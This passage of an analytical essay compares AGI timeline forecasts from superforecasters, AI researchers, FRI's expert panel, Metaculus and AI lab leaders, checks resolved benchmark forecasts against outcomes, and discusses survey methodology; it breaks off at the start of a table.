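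The panel gave AGI a 12% chance by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Linear interpolation between the last two figures gives a median of about 2085. That is much later than the tournament's forecast of 2060 for advanced AI, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two forecasts. However, the panel's 40% by 2070 is about three times the 13% that superforecasters gave in FRI's survey.

The same panel gave an 80% chance that by 2070 it would be possible and affordable to build what Carlsmith calls APS systems. These can plan, understand their strategic situation and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy. Carlsmith notes that 80% for APS systems and 40% for AGI are compatible because the definitions differ, but he isn't sure the differences justify such a large gap.

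Carlsmith's report had given APS systems only a 65% chance, so here the superforecasters expected powerful AI sooner than a specialist did. They also disagreed widely among themselves. In the first round, which Good Judgment collected in September 2022, 21 superforecasters gave APS systems probabilities ranging from 5% to 91.5%. The median was 75% for the ten who were also AI experts and 60% for the other eleven. AI expertise may have raised their estimates slightly, but people with the same expertise and similar forecasting records still differed by as much as 80 percentage points.

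### Why was Metaculus so much earlier?

On the day the tournament closed, the Metaculus median was 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for general AI, according to Hadshar. Advanced AI was harder than weak AGI and easier than general AI, so Metaculus users would presumably have given it a date between those two. The superforecasters' date for advanced AI was at least 20 years later than that.

The superforecasters' late dates count strongly against one version of the forecasting-method explanation, in which practice and scoring teach people to expect AGI sooner than researchers do. Superforecasters have more practice and more experience of being scored than most Metaculus users. The tournament's rules can't explain the late dates either, because its AI experts worked under the same rules and gave an earlier date, 2046.

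Training might instead push people towards later dates. Forecasters often start from how frequently similar things have happened, then adjust for the details of each case. This works well for elections and wars, which have happened many times, but AGI has no obvious precedent. Among the models Epoch AI compares, one starts from the decades in which researchers tried and failed to build transformative AI, and gives it an 11% chance of arriving by 2050. Another starts from trends in computing power and gives it a 47% chance.

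A good forecaster could choose either kind of model. Epoch AI calculates a median of 2043 from the forecasts of Samotsvety (2023), whose members also have strong records. It says the team had moved its dates earlier largely by relying less on the first kind of model and more on the second. A record on short-range questions doesn't show which kind is right for AGI. The tournament's early questions didn't settle this either, since the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

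Metaculus users' forecasts had previously been closer to the superforecasters'. One tournament team wrote that the site's AGI date had moved 15 years earlier "in recent months", to 2042, after a series of impressive new models. The previous date must have been about 2057, close to the superforecasters' 2060. Metaculus users changed their forecasts in response to the new models, while at least some of the superforecasters' teams discussed the same news and decided that it was too recent to count for much.

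Interest in AI explains differences in how people react to AI news more easily than forecasting skill does. Metaculus' AGI forecasters probably follow AI closely, whereas FRI recruited its superforecasters for their record on other subjects. If forecasting skill has a separate effect, the tournament results suggest that it leads people to give later dates. That would make platforms' dates later than researchers', the reverse of the usual order.

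## Who has been more accurate on AI forecasts that have come due?

The 2022 tournament also included questions with short deadlines, so some of the disagreement between superforecasters and experts can now be checked against outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, and the superforecasters were further off.

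| What happened | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance domain experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
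| *Average* | *9.7%* | *24.6%* |

Participants spread their probability over the possible scores or dates, and these figures are the share they put on what happened. Someone who gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events should see about ten of them happen, so a single outcome that was given 9.7% would be weak evidence of poor forecasting.

All four outcomes happened. If they were unrelated, multiplying the probabilities gives the whole set a chance of about 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 under the experts', which makes the experts' forecasts look about 65 times better.

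But the outcomes were closely related, because better language models make all four more likely. In the extreme case, the other three happen whenever the least likely one, the Olympiad result, does. The chance of all four is then the chance of the Olympiad result, which superforecasters put at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%, so the experts look about 3.7 times better. The right figure is somewhere between 3.7 and 65, and probably nearer to 3.7.

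### Were the experts better informed or just more optimistic?

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the tournament's most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to rule out chance.

The questions on climate technology help to explain why the experts' advantage on AI disappeared. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. They may have done better on AI because they understood it, or because people tend to be optimistic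 about technology in their own field.

Most individual forecasters also did worse than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. FRI says this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Predicting no change would have worked very poorly for AI scores.

### Enthusiasts' forecasts for 2025

Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected AGI to arrive much earlier. Around the start of 2025, they forecast the best scores that AI would reach on five benchmarks by the end of the year, and Epoch AI compared their forecasts with the results.

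| Benchmark | Best score before the forecasts | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 matches human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

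These are good forecasts for a year in which several scores rose steeply. The largest error was on Cybench, where some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous.

Respondents did worse on revenue. Although they were AI enthusiasts, they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined total of only $16 billion a year by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

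People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. Individual accuracy scores ran from about −6 to 2, with the early group averaging −0.014 and the later group 0.059. If the groups were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time.

This survey is the most direct evidence on whether accurate forecasters expect AGI early or late, and it supports neither. But few respondents expected HLMI after 2040, so the "later" group mostly had dates in the 2030s. We therefore can't learn much from the survey about people who expect HLMI in 2047 or 2060.

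### How people can agree on benchmarks and not on AGI

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, disagree about when AGI will arrive. Lifland's median was about 2031 when they compared views, while Erdil has argued publicly that AGI is several decades away. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI.

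Suppose two people both expect AI to complete week-long programming tasks by 2028. One forecasts AGI in 2030, thinking such a system will need two more years to learn the rest of office work. The other forecasts AGI in 2050, thinking the rest depends on skills that nobody can yet test or train well. If AI can complete the programming tasks in 2028, both will have been right about programming, and we will know no more about which AGI date to believe.

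METR's time horizon is an estimate of how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's daily work. METR's test tasks come with clear instructions and a computer can mark them, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that are hard to score.

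Tests of messier work in late 2026 produced much weaker results. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own real work and none met the standard it expects of an employee, even though two had the highest scores on its capability index.

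In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates from benchmark scores that the best model in September could do tasks 26.7 hours long with 80% success. OpenAI's records of AI use by its own researchers imply about 12 minutes, and Google's about 9. The difference is partly because the best model belonged to neither company. In Naam's like-for-like comparison, the benchmark estimates are still 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of the tasks in the companies' records may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the companies' figures too low, but that seems unlikely to account for a factor of 30.

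Lifland could answer that AI will soon learn this kind of work too, and Erdil could answer that he had expected the difficulty. They disagree about how long AI will keep doing better on tests than in jobs, and no benchmark forecast for 2025 or 2026 settles that.

### Forecasts that events overtook

FRI also runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer new questions every month. Some of its forecasts were soon out of date. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

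The result came five years earlier than the experts expected, but the set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the post. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Each of the four best earlier models had solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. A couple of problems that happened to suit GPT-5.2 could therefore account for a large part of the jump.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five. When the survey opened, the highest measurement was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview,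 so most of the growth the panel expected by December had already happened.

METR's November figure of up to 27 hours, from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is a 50% horizon. GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes was about five and a half times its 80% horizon of 25 minutes. As a rough guess, the same ratio would put the matching 80% horizon for November at about five hours. The panel's forecasts were therefore probably too low, but experts and superforecasters were too low by almost the same amount.

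Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who now works at METR, made a median forecast of 24 hours for the 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 60% chance of between about 15 and 40 hours. A month later METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, much closer to her January forecast.

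METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison isn't exact, and all these numbers are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that if METR's human completion times were systematically off by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true value could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, which includes Cotra's whole January range but not 100 hours. The doubling time hardly changed in the analysis, so forecasts of the trend can be scored more reliably than forecasts of a particular horizon.

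The forecasters with some of the earliest AGI dates have made mistakes in both directions. *AI 2027* predicted SWE-Bench scores of 85% by the end of August 2025, but LessWrong user tdko noted that month that the best score was 75%. It reached only 80.9% by the end of the year. The scenario's faster projection also put the 80% horizon at four hours by then, but the best measurement was still 1.5 hours the following April. Progress then exceeded their forecasts, and by November 2026 Lifland and colleagues were trying to explain why their model had underestimated how much AI was speeding up research.

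### Milestones from the researchers' survey

The 2023 researcher survey also covered 39 narrower tasks. Researchers gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to do each of these two by 2028: build a payment website from scratch, and download and fine-tune a language model without help. AI seems to have managed both early. Fine-tuning a model is one of the RE-Bench problems, on which AI passed the human experts' average score in 2025. Cotra reports that by early 2026 agents had written a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, so they can probably build a payment website too.

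A forecast is not seriously wrong if the event happens two or three years before its 50% date. The researchers were much further off on mathematics. They expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those, so its proof in November 2026 makes 2050 look far too late, even if we count it as only half a success for AI because Alpöge guided the work.

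However, lists of milestones that AI has already reached make forecasters seem to underestimate progress more than they do. In 2026, we can score a forecast of 2050 only if the event has come early. If it won't come until 2070, nobody will know for decades. Suppose researchers predict that AI will first complete 20 tasks in 2040, and they are right on average, with half completed before 2040 and half after. Every task that AI has completed by 2026 will still show an error of at least 14 years. A fair test needs questions with a fixed deadline, which resolve whether or not the event happens. Most of the tournament's and AI Digest's questions had such deadlines.

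### Lab leaders' deadlines

Lab leaders have mostly erred in the opposite direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five well-known predictions by September 2026 and counted only one as correct, the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. Amodei, Musk and Altman made three of the four incorrect predictions.

**Amodei** made the clearest numerical forecast, and it was wrong about the industry, though it may have been right about his own company. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in 12 months. The first deadline passed in September 2025, and in October he said the forecast had come true within Anthropic and some companies it works with. But more than a year after that deadline,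 AI was writing only a little over 75% of the production code at Google, which had enormous resources and its own models.

**Musk** posted in March 2024 that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year". At the end of 2025, AI still failed more than a quarter of OSWorld's simple computer tasks, and almost a year later Hong found that it fell short of an ordinary employee's standard. "Probably" could mean 60%, in which case we should expect him to be wrong 40% of the time. But he has also pushed back his date, from less than two years away in March 2024 to another one to two years away in September 2026.

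**Altman** is harder to grade. He wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss, but "may" fits almost any result, and he gave no number for how much output had to change.

Three misses chosen from the most publicized predictions are a poor sample, since nobody keeps a list of the modest forecasts that executives got right. Leaders who expect AGI late have also been wrong. In January 2022, LeCun told Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, but within about a year chatbots could explain this.

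### How much should these records count?

Superforecasters and researchers underestimated what AI could do in tests and mathematics, whereas Amodei, Musk and Altman overestimated how soon it would replace or outdo people at work. AGI requires both kinds of ability, so each record bears on only part of the problem. Together they don't show that the platforms, whose AGI forecasts fall in between, are right.

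The evidence on forecasting platforms is broad but mostly not about AI. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. Events generally happened about as often as forecasters predicted, though there were systematic errors in some important areas. The forecasts looked hours to years ahead, and nobody has checked a platform's forecast of an invention decades away in this way.

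FRI found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and the risk of catastrophe they expected by 2100. This finding doesn't cover AGI dates, but together with the AI Digest result it suggests that picking the most accurate forecasters wouldn't tell us whether to expect AGI early or late.

The records justify a few adjustments. The superforecasters' 2060 date from 2022 deserves less weight because they also expected slow AI progress, and were wrong within three years. The researchers' 2047 date deserves a smaller reduction in weight because they too underestimated progress, mainly in mathematics. When a lab leader predicts a date by which AI will take over some kind of work, it is sensible to add at least a year or two. These adjustments are too imprecise to choose between 2030 and 2040 for AGI.

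The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. If he has, that would be strong evidence in the experts' favour, because they gave it nine times the probability. If he hasn't, the result would barely distinguish the two groups, because the superforecasters gave that outcome 99% and the experts 91%.

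## Why did experts surveyed in 2026 still give dates near 2050?

In spring 2026, FRI asked a large group of experts when AGI would arrive, and their median answer was 2050. The researchers' 2047 date for HLMI comes from a 2023 survey, before there were any reasoning models or useful coding agents. If that survey's age were the main reason its date looks late, the experts asked in 2026 should have given dates much closer to the platforms'.

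### Who answered

The experts belong to FRI's monthly panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and is due to run until 2028. Members explain their forecasts in writing. FRI's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), says the aim is to map the full range of views about AI and the reasons for them.

In the first three waves, the 339 experts came from four fields:

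- 119 worked on AI policy, at places such as RAND, Brookings and Epoch AI.
- 76 were computer scientists, 41 of them professors.
- 76 worked in the AI industry, 20 of them at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.
- 68 were economists, 54 of them professors.

FRI also recruited 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers it weights to match the US population.

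Grace and colleagues' survey covers AI research more evenly than a panel of people FRI picked for their standing. But FRI can ask the same people the same question again. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, argues that this may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

Panel members probably spend less time on each answer than people did in FRI's 2022 tournament, which lasted four months. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) describes his own forecasts for the panel as formal but rushed.

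### What FRI asked about AGI

FRI ran the panel's eighth wave from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, across all sectors, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (judged by 2025 performance) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
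- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

FRI asked indirectly when such a system would exist. Members estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this to happen, assuming it did.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming it happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

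FRI's milestone is easier than HLMI in most ways. HLMI requires machines to do every task, including plumbing and surgery, more cheaply than people. FRI left out physical work, allowed the system to fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job, and let it cost up to five times as much as a person. But FRI's system must beat a very good professional and be for sale. A system that a company built and kept for its own use might count as HLMI but would not count as AGI under FRI's definition.

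It is also slightly unclear which standard members had in mind. A footnote to FRI's summary describes the milestone as a commercial system that exceeds "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Any member who used that description would have been giving a date for a harder milestone.

### From 2050 to an overall median

The panel's 2050 date isn't directly comparable to the researchers' 2047 because it applies only if agreement comes before 2100, a condition the researchers' date doesn't have. The median expert gave a 20% chance that agreement wouldn't come by then.

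Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 gives the panel's overall probability. The chance of agreement by 2050 is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the experts' 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so linear interpolation gives a date of 2057 or 2058.

| Year | Chance if agreement comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
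|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2057–58 | 62.5% (by interpolation) | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The straight line probably puts the date slightly too late. The experts spread the second quarter of their probability over 11 years and the third quarter over the 15 years from 2050 to 2065, so they thought agreement was less likely in each later year. More than half of that third quarter should therefore fall in the first half of the 15 years.

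A bigger problem is that the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers, so the expert in the middle on one may not be in the middle on the other. Here are three imaginary experts, each with an upper quartile 15 years after their median. In cases A and B, they give the same chances and the same three years but pair them differently.

| Chance before 2100 | Case A: year if it happens | Case A: overall 50% date | Case B: year if it happens | Case B: overall 50% date |
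|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2035 | 2037 | 2050 | 2052 |
| 80% | 2060 | 2068 | 2035 | 2043 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2100 | 2060 | 2100 |
| *Median: 80%* | *2050* | *2068* | *2050* | *2052* |

In both cases the group medians are 80% and 2050, as in the real panel, and combining them gives 2057 or 2058. But the middle expert's overall date is 2068 in case A and 2052 in case B.

The shortcut works well if the people who think AGI is most likely also expect it soonest, because the same person then gives the median answer to both questions. This seems plausible for most experts, so the late 2050s is a reasonable estimate.

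A more exact date would require working from each person's answers, as Grace and colleagues did. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that their method involves several judgement calls, so the researchers' date of 2047 also depends partly on the analysts' choices.

### The date did not get earlier

Experts surveyed in spring 2026 expected a milestone easier than HLMI in 2050 on the most favourable reading of their answers, and in the late 2050s on the fairest reading. Neither date is earlier than the one researchers gave in 2023. Metaculus' median for general AI moved from 2033 to 2030 in the same half-year, so the experts' date was at least 17 years later than the platform's, and probably closer to 25.

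This is strong evidence against the survey-age explanation, under which most of the gap should have closed. The answers were two and a half years newer, but the gap was at least as wide as before.

Different milestones can't easily explain the gap either. The AI Futures Project expects TED-AI around the end of 2027, more than 20 years before the typical panel member expects FRI's AGI, even though TED-AI is a similar milestone and at least as hard to reach.

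The researchers' 2047 date in 2023 and the panel's 2050 date in 2026 were both 24 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the possibility that researchers moved to 2047 because they have long tended to place AGI roughly 15 to 25 years ahead, not because of what AI could do. The panel's 2050 would fit that habit. But the panel's overall median is more than 30 years away, and the researchers' dates were 45 years away in 2016 and 38 years away in 2022, so the distance has not been fixed.

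FRI could test this by repeating the AGI question before the panel ends. If members always think of AGI as 24 years away, then in 2028 they will say 2052. If they are responding to evidence, their dates could move earlier or later, and those who change theirs should be able to say what they learned.

Todd cites a newer AI Impacts survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at top conferences, conducted in December 2024 and posted in September 2026. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Researchers in the 2023 survey had said about 2050, so another year of progress had not brought the date forward. This is only one milestone, and researchers could have changed their HLMI date without changing this one. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that researchers' dates get earlier whenever AI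 improves.

Panel members gave their answers before the autumn's mathematical proofs and METR's report on Anthropic. FRI held two more waves by early July, covering the risks and benefits of AI. The panel's forecasts may have changed since May, as the AI Futures Project's did. But Metaculus users brought their median forward by only about seven months between the middle of the year and November, and a shift of that size would leave the experts' overall median in the 2050s.

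### Was it the wrong kind of expert?

Asking published AI researchers the 2023 questions again would be the strictest test of the survey-age explanation. FRI's panel is a substitute, and only 22% of its experts are computer scientists. If economists and policy analysts expect AGI much later than researchers do, the panel could give 2050 even if researchers had moved to 2035.

FRI's early results make this less likely. In the first three waves, FRI compared computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy experts with one another on every question where one answer clearly meant more AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. If the groups held identical views, chance would produce about 20.

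Most of the groups had around 70 people, though, so a difference had to be fairly large to be statistically significant. The comparisons were also about milestones in 2030 and 2040, and two groups can agree about 2030 but disagree about later years. The results make a 15-year gap between computer scientists and the others look doubtful, but they don't rule out a five-year gap.

FRI also found no sign that industry professionals expected faster progress than academics, as they might if they knew something that others don't. But only about a quarter of the industry professionals worked at one of the five leading companies, and 20 people spread across five companies are too few to show what staff at any one of them believe.

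The surveys also combine answers differently. FRI reports the median expert, whereas Grace and colleagues' averages give more weight to a minority with very early dates. This may partly explain why the researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey reached a 25% chance around 2032, while FRI's panel reaches it only around 2042. The method matters less at 50%, where people with very late dates pull the average the other way.

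### Asking what the panel will say

FRI asked what panel members would agree on because it wants to score their forecasts. In 2050 people may still argue about whether AGI exists, but anyone could count a panel's votes. The drawback is that each answer combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel.

This caused a dispute soon after the white paper came out in November 2025. FRI had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what percentage of panel members would choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which FRI reported as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match rapid progress.

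Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake, and the pseudonymous writer titotal explained it in detail. A forecast that 23% of people will vote for something does not mean it has a 23% chance of happening. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

Even asking how the majority of a panel will vote gives a different answer from asking about AI itself. In titotal's example, someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They think the panel would choose "rapid" 90% of the time if it happened and 20% of the time if it didn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36. If FRI reported this 36% as a belief about AI, it would overstate the person's belief by more than half.

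FRI corrected its report to say that the average expert thought 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario. The correction probably didn't make the data usable, because nobody knows which question people believed they were answering. The scenarios were three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster said he had misread the question.

Ezra Karger of FRI defended asking experts how the panel would vote. If Bob is so stubborn that he will call progress rapid whatever happens, his own future vote contains no information, but his forecast of his colleagues' votes is still informative, and FRI can reward him if it is right. Karger also said that the mistake did not greatly affect the report's main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence.

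titotal accepted that the rest of the report could stand but replied that one such question can't separate the two beliefs. A member who expects rapid progress with 50% confidence and trusts the panel gives the same answer as one who thinks the panel will vote at random. The remedy titotal suggests is to ask people directly what they expect from AI, then add a question about the panel that FRI can score.

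The AGI question avoids the worst of this problem, because members gave the probability that a majority would agree rather than the share of people who would. But their answers still depend on how much they trust the panel. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2050 and uses the error rates from titotal's example should answer 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55%. If they think the panel would never announce AGI too soon, they should answer 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%. Near 2050 the experts' overall probability rises by one to two percentage points a year, so an error of five points would make their date three or four years earlier or later.

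Agreement probably comes late more often than early. A member can say that the definition hasn't been met if AI still falls short in just one occupation. Members may also look for signs of AGI in the economy, where many of them expect slow change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by only 5% in 2050, even if AI progress is rapid up to 2030. In that rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, but some people might look at ordinary growth figures and doubt that AGI had arrived.

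The requirement that AGI be commercially available could add further delay. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some members noted that Anthropic had already voluntarily held back its Mythos model.

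Subtracting a five-year delay for all these reasons would move the overall median to about 2052. For the median to match Metaculus' date, a majority would have to deny that AGI existed for about 25 years after it arrived, which is hard to believe. Members also had to imagine who would be voting, since the panel is due to end in 2028.

### Eight-hour tasks by 2030, AGI by 2050

Another answer from the same survey wave helps explain why the experts' AGI date is so late. FRI asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours, with 80% success on METR's benchmark. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037.

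The experts therefore expect a gap of roughly 20 years between AI that can do a day's programming and AI that can do nearly all office work. This is closer to Erdil's position than to Lifland's. On this view, software tasks with clear instructions are the easy part, and every other profession has its own difficulties, which AI will overcome one at a time. Those difficulties matter more under FRI's definition because it includes the word "every", so the slowest occupation determines the date of AGI.

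AI will probably reach the eight-hour mark sooner than either group said. A rough conversion of METR's November figure gave an 80% horizon of about five hours. If that keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass eight hours early in 2027, about three years before the experts' date. Making the experts' AGI date three years earlier as well would put it in 2047, still well after the platforms' dates. The experts would give a much earlier date only if they also shortened the 20 years they expect between the eight-hour mark and AGI.

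### Superforecasters are no longer later

In FRI's 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than AI experts did. By 2026, superforecasters expected AGI three years earlier than the panel's experts did.

| When FRI asked | Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Median date for advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 (AI experts) |
| After the 2022 tournament | Chance of AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% (all experts) |
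| Mid-2025 | Expected impact of AI by 2040 | 7.50 | 7.86 |
| April–May 2026 | Expected impact of AI by 2040 | 7.89 | 8.06 |
| April–May 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | 2028 | 2030 |
| April–May 2026 | Median date for AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 | 2050 |
| May–June 2026 | Chance of a major harm caused by AI by 2050 | 70% | 62% |

A major harm here means an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The impact scores use forecaster Nate Silver's scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10.

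The impact question is the only one in the table that FRI asked the same people twice. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average score rose by 0.39 over nine months and the experts' by 0.20, which narrowed the gap between the two groups from 0.36 to 0.17. The superforecasters' most common description of AI changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026.

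So the same superforecasters did change their minds, by about twice as much as the experts. But they still expected slightly less impact from AI than the experts did, so the usual order hasn't reversed on every question.

Individual scores also changed more than the averages suggest, rising by more than one point for 15% of participants and falling by more than one point for 11%. Some of this is probably noise, since people seldom give the same number when they answer a vague question twice in nine months. About a third of the roughly 400 experts and superforecasters on the early panel are also missing from the comparison. If those who kept answering were the most excited about AI, the figures could overstate how far the groups as a whole moved.

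No such comparison exists for the longer period since 2022. The superforecasters' AGI date is 13 years earlier than their date for advanced AI, while the experts' AGI date is four years later than their own date for advanced AI. Taken literally, these dates would mean that the experts became more sceptical during four years in which AI improved faster than they had forecast.

A more likely reason is that the two groups of experts were chosen differently. The tournament had few AI experts, and its experts as a whole had unusually close ties to effective altruism. LEAP's experts are a much larger group from a wider range of fields. They were also forecasting a harder milestone than the tournament's four tests, which would make their date later even if their views were the same.

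The tournament's follow-up survey offers a better comparison, because its AGI question was also about replacing human labour. Experts then gave AGI a 25% chance by 2070, whereas LEAP's experts give it about 40% by 2050. The superforecasters' estimate went from 13% by 2070 to about 40% by 2047. On these figures, both groups now expect AGI sooner, and the superforecasters' forecasts changed more. Part of the change comes from the definitions, since the 2026 question left out physical work, which the earlier one included.

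The three-year gap between the groups in 2026 is small and could disappear or reverse in another survey. There is stronger evidence that the 14-year gap from 2022 is gone, because the superforecasters also match or overtake the experts on several other questions. The superforecasters' much later dates in 2022 were therefore not a fixed effect of their training.

Superforecasters have moved towards the experts, not towards Metaculus. Their 2047 date is at least 14 years later than the Metaculus median in the first half of 2026, and even that assumes AGI comes before 2100. If practice and scoring explained the platforms' early dates, superforecasters should be closer to Metaculus users than to economists and computer scientists.

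## Why do some platform questions give later dates than researcher surveys?

Metaculus users expect general AI in 2030, 17 years before the researchers' date of 2047 for HLMI. But the median falls after 2047 on some of the site's other questions. In October 2025, for example, forecasters gave the world economy a 50% chance of growing by more than 30% in a single year by January 2055. The question isn't explicitly about AI, but it is hard to think of anything else that could make the economy grow that fast. Someone who quoted this question instead of the one about general AI could report that platforms expect AI to change the world later than researchers do.

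### From passing tests to changing the economy

A system could meet the conditions of the general AI question in a demonstration that affected nobody else, but other Metaculus questions depend on AI's effects on the world. Of those, *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) is the closest to an AGI question. Longterm Wiki describes its milestone as AI that can compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years.

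The questions with the most demanding criteria use economic statistics, so they can resolve even if nobody agrees on what counts as advanced AI. In Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020), forecasters predict the first year in which world output, adjusted for inflation, is more than 30% above its previous peak. The economy would have to grow at least ten times as fast as the usual 2% or 3% a year. Metaculus' *In what year will world energy consumption first exceed 130%* applies the same test to energy use. This is probably even harder to meet, because people can raise output by using energy more efficiently, but they would have to build new power stations or wells before energy use could jump by 30%.

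| Milestone | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
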